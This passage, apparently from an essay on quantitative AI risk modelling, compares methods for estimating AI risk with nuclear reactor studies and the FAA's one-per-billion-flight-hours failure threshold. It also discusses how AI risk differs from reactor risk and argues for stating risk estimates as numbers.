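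In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range instead of a single figure. They also describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that places risks in broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude. Bands lose detail but discourage readers from making too much of small differences.

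Giving estimates as ranges does not solve the shortage of qualified people. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts understand both AI and the area at risk, and that questioning them properly is expensive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that these experts may also give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure. If they share that bias, even a wide range can miss the true value.

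### Borrowing a threshold from aviation

Regulators can use an estimate of risk only if they have a limit to compare it with. Murray and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for aircraft. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Aviation regulators derived this figure partly from accident records. According to their guidance, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

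Only the last step can easily be copied for AI. There is no record of catastrophes to start from, and nobody knows how many distinct ways a general-purpose AI system could cause one. The choice of unit is also a problem. If people used an AI system for a total of a billion hours a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one every day on average. A one-in-a-billion limit per year or per company would be very different.

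It makes more sense for AI regulators to borrow the method than the number. They could decide how much total harm they would tolerate, divide it among the ways that harm might happen, and require evidence that each stays within its share. The calculation would still depend on judgement, but readers could see which parts did.

### Where AI differs from reactors

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors whose designs stayed largely the same for years and whose parts had been used in other industries. AI developers release new systems within months, and few of a system's parts have failure rates that carry over to the next version. The cyber models' "state of the art" dates from October 2025, so it was soon out of date. Linking the estimates to benchmark tasks was meant to make them easier to update, but this works only if the tasks continue to reflect what attackers can do.

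A larger difference is that the reactor study left sabotage out of its probabilities, whereas every event in a model of cybercrime is deliberate and the criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A past success rate may therefore stop being useful once criminals have learned from it.

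Copies of the same AI system also share the same weaknesses, so a method that defeats the safeguards of one copy of a language model will often work on every copy. This is a common-cause failure on a much larger scale than among reactors, where a fault in one may be absent from the next.

AI is easier to study than reactors in one respect, because operating experience can build up faster. Driverless cars, for example, drove 271 million miles within a few years. Researchers can therefore quickly collect useful counts of frequent, limited harms from AI, although they cannot estimate the risk of extinction this way because nobody would survive to correct the estimate.

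### The case for making comparisons anyway

Even if nobody compares the risks, governments have to divide money and attention between AI, pandemics and other dangers, and cities have to decide whether to allow robotaxis. Those decisions depend on beliefs about risk, which other people cannot examine unless the decision-makers state them as numbers. The experiments with jurors also suggest that people judge small risks poorly when they have nothing to compare them with.

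Numerical estimates can also be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the yearly totals show no such increase, the modellers have to find out why. A warning that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test. Breaking an estimate into parts shows whether two experts disagree about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the harm they would do.

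The most useful comparisons are between real alternatives that cause the same kind of harm, such as a robotaxi and the taxi it would replace, or cybercrime before and after a new AI system becomes available. For extinction risk, a comparison with reactors can show how strict a proposed limit is, but it cannot make the risk estimate more reliable, and it needs to include the period, who made the estimate and how far other specialists disagree.
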